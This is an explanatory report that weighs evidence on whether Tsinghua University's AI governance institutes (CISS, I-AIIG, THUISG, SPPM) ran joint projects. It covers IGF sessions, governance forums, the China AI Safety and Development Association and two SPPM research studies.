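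The nearest connection is indirect, through I-AIIG, where Su has been an academic member and Xiao is vice dean. Both have Xue Lan as a colleague there, but that is not evidence that THUISG and CISS have worked together.

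## How to judge whether a project was joint

Two Tsinghua bodies have clearly worked together when an event program, title page or funding statement names both as organizers, authors or funders. Co-authors from different bodies are weaker evidence, since professors can write a paper together without involving either body. A shared speaker or a reposted article shows very little, because the host may have chosen the speaker, or the editor the article, without consulting the other body.

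CISS and I-AIIG have met the highest standard at least once. According to CISS's *The 75th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2023), the two co-organized a seminar on global AI governance on September 10, 2023. More than ten experts attended, from universities, think tanks, the National University of Defense Technology and two technology companies. A citation of the seminar should name both bodies.

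A May 2026 seminar on the risks of the most advanced AI and the room for China-US cooperation should be credited to CISS, not counted as joint. Xiao Qian, who has posts at both institutes, moderated it, but CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026) names CISS as the host and introduces her as its deputy director. Her second post isn't enough to make the seminar joint, because by that standard almost everything she does would be a joint project.

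The test's one weakness is that it relies on names, so a single team with several institutional names can look like several organizers.

### Three sessions at the Internet Governance Forum

THUISG has helped run sessions at the IGF since at least 2022, and the list of organizers has changed each time.

| Year | Government organizer | Tsinghua organizers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A bureau of the CAC | THUISG and CSTEP, as hosts |
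| 2023 | The same CAC bureau | Four people: Su Jun and Shi Guangyu (THUISG), Zhang Fang (CSTEP), Ren Tianpei (SPPM) |
| 2025 | None named | THUISG, CSTEP and the Tsinghua-Range institute |

Two Tsinghua bodies held the 2022 event jointly with China's internet regulator, the CAC, so it shouldn't be cited as independent academic work. A deputy head of the CAC bureau gave the opening speech. The speakers promoted AI social experiments as a method and, according to IGF's report, called for a global academic alliance, a cooperation fund and a platform for sharing data from the experiments.

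IGF's *Open Forum #30 Intelligent Society Governance Based on Experimentalism* (2023) lists individuals as co-organizers and names their institutions only in their job titles. This is weaker evidence that the institutions took part than if they had been listed as co-organizers themselves. In practice it probably made little difference, since Su and Zhang had also been on the 2022 program.

The three Tsinghua names in 2025 probably represent one team around Su Jun rather than a broader partnership. Su holds or has held a leading post in each. Zhang Fang, CSTEP's deputy director, moderated all three sessions. Ren Tianpei, who was a doctoral candidate at SPPM in 2023, also worked on all three. In the 2023 captions, Zhang seems to introduce herself as coming from THUISG, though IGF warns that its captions can omit words.

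Range's chair, Zhou Chaonan, also credited the work to the company and "Professor Su Jun's team at Tsinghua University", according to IGF's report of the 2025 session. Separate staff lists with few names in common would be good evidence that the three bodies are not one team. They do differ formally, since one has a corporate partner and CSTEP belongs to SPPM. A citation should therefore name all three, but anyone asking how much support an idea has across Tsinghua should count them as one group.

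The sources also differ on who heads the joint institute. Tsinghua SPPM said in April 2024 that Su led it as president, while the IGF program in June 2025 listed Zhou as the institute's director. Both could be right if Su runs the research and Zhou chairs a board, or the leadership may have changed between those dates. Giving each title with its source and date is safest.

### The book launched in 2025

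The 2025 session launched a book of ten Chinese case studies by Su Jun and Zhou Chaonan. Its English title appears as both *The Chinese Story of Intelligent Society Development and Governance* and *The China Stories of Intelligent Society Development and Governance*, so a library search should start with the authors' names. Su presented an executive summary that day and, according to the IGF transcript, said Springer would publish the full book the following year.

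The cases come from research in several cities, including Ordos in Inner Mongolia. Their subjects include fairer access to education in remote mountain areas, workplace safety, public health and social governance. Su valued the cases because they came from ordinary people. He said they showed how AI improves people's lives, but he didn't explain how the ten were chosen or whether any failures were considered. The book is therefore better evidence of what the program's leaders consider a success than of how AI usually turns out.

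The event program is a poor guide to the book's contents because it announced a different publication, a 2025 edition of *Research on Intelligent Society Development and Governance*. That edition would cover subjects such as polarization and the power of online platforms and include an index for measuring AI's social effects. Zhou said that she and Su had launched an earlier book with almost the same title at the 2024 forum in Saudi Arabia. The launch may have taken place at the session covered in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #172 Major challenges and gaps in intelligent society governance* (2024).

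Zhou called the case book an achievement of Range's partnership with Tsinghua, so it should be credited to its two authors and the Tsinghua-Range institute. THUISG helped organize the launch, but that does not make it the publisher.

### CISS at I-AIIG's annual forum

I-AIIG hosted the first International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in December 2020, with support from the UN Development Programme, according to Tsinghua University. CISS organized one session, on AI and international security, where it presented early results from its project with Brookings. The Chinese experts proposed a "traffic light" rule for the data used by AI weapons, which would bar attacks on civilian targets and allow attacks only on fully identified military targets. CISS (2020) names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as supporters of the research.

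These bodies did cooperate, but each had its own part. I-AIIG should get credit for the forum, CISS for the session, and CISS and Brookings for the research.

CISS ran another session in 2021, this time with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. Eleven experts from seven countries discussed whether AI would start new arms races and how to manage the risk, according to CISS (2021). I-AIIG's *About the Forum* (2022) lists Tsinghua as the 2022 host, I-AIIG as organizer, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue among the supporting partners. There may have been a security session that year too, but the Centre's support doesn't show that CISS ran one.

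In 2023 the forum moved to Hong Kong, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) organized it with Tsinghua. HKUST's *Speakers* (2023) lists people from three of the Tsinghua bodies:

- Chen Qi, a deputy director of CISS
- Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian, as vice deans of I-AIIG
- Zhu Xufeng, dean of SPPM

Chen's panel was part of a session run by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization that works on AI safety. His appearance is evidence only of shared speakers and doesn't make CISS an organizer of the forum.

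The same session produced much better evidence of a joint project, though CISS was not part of it. Concordia AI (2023) released a draft report on good safety practices for developers of advanced AI and named four organizations as co-authors: I-AIIG, Concordia AI, a governance center at the Shanghai AI Lab, and Tsinghua's Foundation Model Research Center. I-AIIG's closest partners on a subject can therefore be outside the group of institutes that people usually compare it with.

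The later forums had universities as hosts. AI Singapore's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2024* names the National University of Singapore, Tsinghua and HKUST, and the University of Melbourne joined them as a host in 2025. I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025) says that Xue Lan chaired the plenary session in Melbourne, and doesn't mention CISS. It names only a few of the nearly 100 experts who took part, so someone from CISS could have been there. (The notice is dated November 10 but describes an event on "November 27 (Wednesday)", which was a Thursday, so "November 2025" is the safest date to give.)

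CISS had a confirmed organizing role in 2020 and 2021 and was represented by a speaker in 2023, which is not enough to call it a regular co-organizer.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China presented this association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. The fullest account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They found that the association was a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its main job was to represent China in international discussions. As of June 2025, it didn't appear to have its own staff or budget, and it showed few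 signs of testing AI models as the British institute does.

I-AIIG has the best-documented role of the Tsinghua governance bodies. It co-hosted the association's debut event with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute in Paris, during an international AI summit. At the event, the association shared a document that called for scientific agreement on "red lines" and for early warnings about AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The document should be credited to the association rather than to the event's two hosts.

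The association's address and phone number are both at Tsinghua, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also reports. The association is therefore based at the university, but these details don't show which institute, if any, runs it.

The Carnegie study profiles four people who helped build the association. Three are at Tsinghua: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying. Yao and Xue have posts at I-AIIG, but Yao also leads Tsinghua's College of AI and may have worked on the association in that role. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, an early analysis, called the exact roles of the people involved "speculative".

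The evidence for CISS is thinner and depends on Fu. She announced the association in a newspaper article and at a side event in Paris, and said it had government support, but its website doesn't mention her. Singer and colleagues describe her as the leader of CISS, although its director is Da Wei. Her work for the association is good evidence that she is involved, but only weak evidence that her center is. Su Jun isn't among the four people the study profiles, and THUISG has no role in its account of the launch. This doesn't settle whether CISS or THUISG is a formal member.

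### SPPM and the electronic engineers

Su Jun and Zhang Fang have also worked with Tsinghua's Department of Electronic Engineering. One of their joint studies, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, is about "information cocoons", in which a platform keeps recommending what a person already likes, so they see a narrower and narrower range of material.

The researchers analyzed the behavior of 570 million users of news and video services, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*. They measured the variety of what people viewed with information entropy, which is high when someone's viewing is spread evenly over many topics and zero when it is all on one. After a year, entropy had fallen for more than 57% of active users.

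The figure alone doesn't show how severe information cocoons are, though the university takes it as a sign of that. It includes falls of any size, and if people's habits varied at random, entropy would fall for about half of them. The size of the falls and a comparison with people who didn't get recommendations matter more, but the university's summary gives neither.

The team also built a mathematical model of how recommendations change what users click on and how those clicks change later recommendations. The model predicts that users will see varied content or end up in a partial or deep cocoon, depending on how closely the algorithm matches content to their past choices and how it responds to likes and dislikes. It also predicts abrupt shifts between these states, so a small change to an algorithm could sometimes have a large effect.

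The second project, AgentSociety, is a computer simulation of a society. Piao, Yan and colleagues (*AgentSociety*, 2026) created more than 10,000 simulated people, each controlled by a large language model, and recorded 5 million of their interactions with each other and their surroundings. They used the simulation to study polarization, the spread of inflammatory messages, a universal basic income, hurricanes and urban sustainability. Researchers could survey or interview the simulated people, or change their circumstances and watch what happened.

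The results matched real-world findings, which the paper presents as evidence that the simulation captures how people behave. That is encouraging, but the language models' training text may include the studies used for comparison. Predicting an event that hasn't happened yet would be a harder test. AgentSociety is also not an AI social experiment in the Chinese policy sense, because no real people take part.

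The university's account of the cocoon study places Su and Zhang at SPPM, and AgentSociety lists them there too. Both projects are still easy to credit to THUISG because of Su, and because information cocoons are among the subjects in the research report announced for the 2025 IGF session. The cocoon study was funded by national research grants to Su, Zhang and Yong Li, the engineering professor who led it. The university describes the study as a collaboration between the engineering department and SPPM, so it passes the test as a joint project of those two.

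Based on its author list, AgentSociety can be described as work by Tsinghua engineers with co-authors from SPPM and the university's Institute of Economics. Two of its 16 authors are at SPPM. THUISG should get credit for either project only if the published paper lists it as an affiliation or acknowledges its support.

### THUISG with I-AIIG or CISS

THUISG does not appear together with I-AIIG or CISS in any of the organizer lists or author credits described above. Those lists and credits cover only a small part of the three bodies' work, so a joint project may well exist.

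Chinese event notices are the best place to look, because they usually name every host. A notice that names two institutes as hosts would be enough to show that they held that event jointly. A search can combine the institutes' full names, such as 智能社会治理研究院 and 人工智能国际治理研究院, with 联合主办 ("jointly hosted"). English searches are less reliable because THUISG's name has several translations.

A page that only mentions both deans would not show that a project was joint. In the June 2022 newsletter from the Educational Informatization Strategy Research Base, for example, Xue's article starts on page 22 and Su's on page 27, in a section with five other authors. The newsletter credits the article just before Xue's to the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. The editors evidently found both men's views on AI governance useful, but neither man needed to know that the other would be in the issue.
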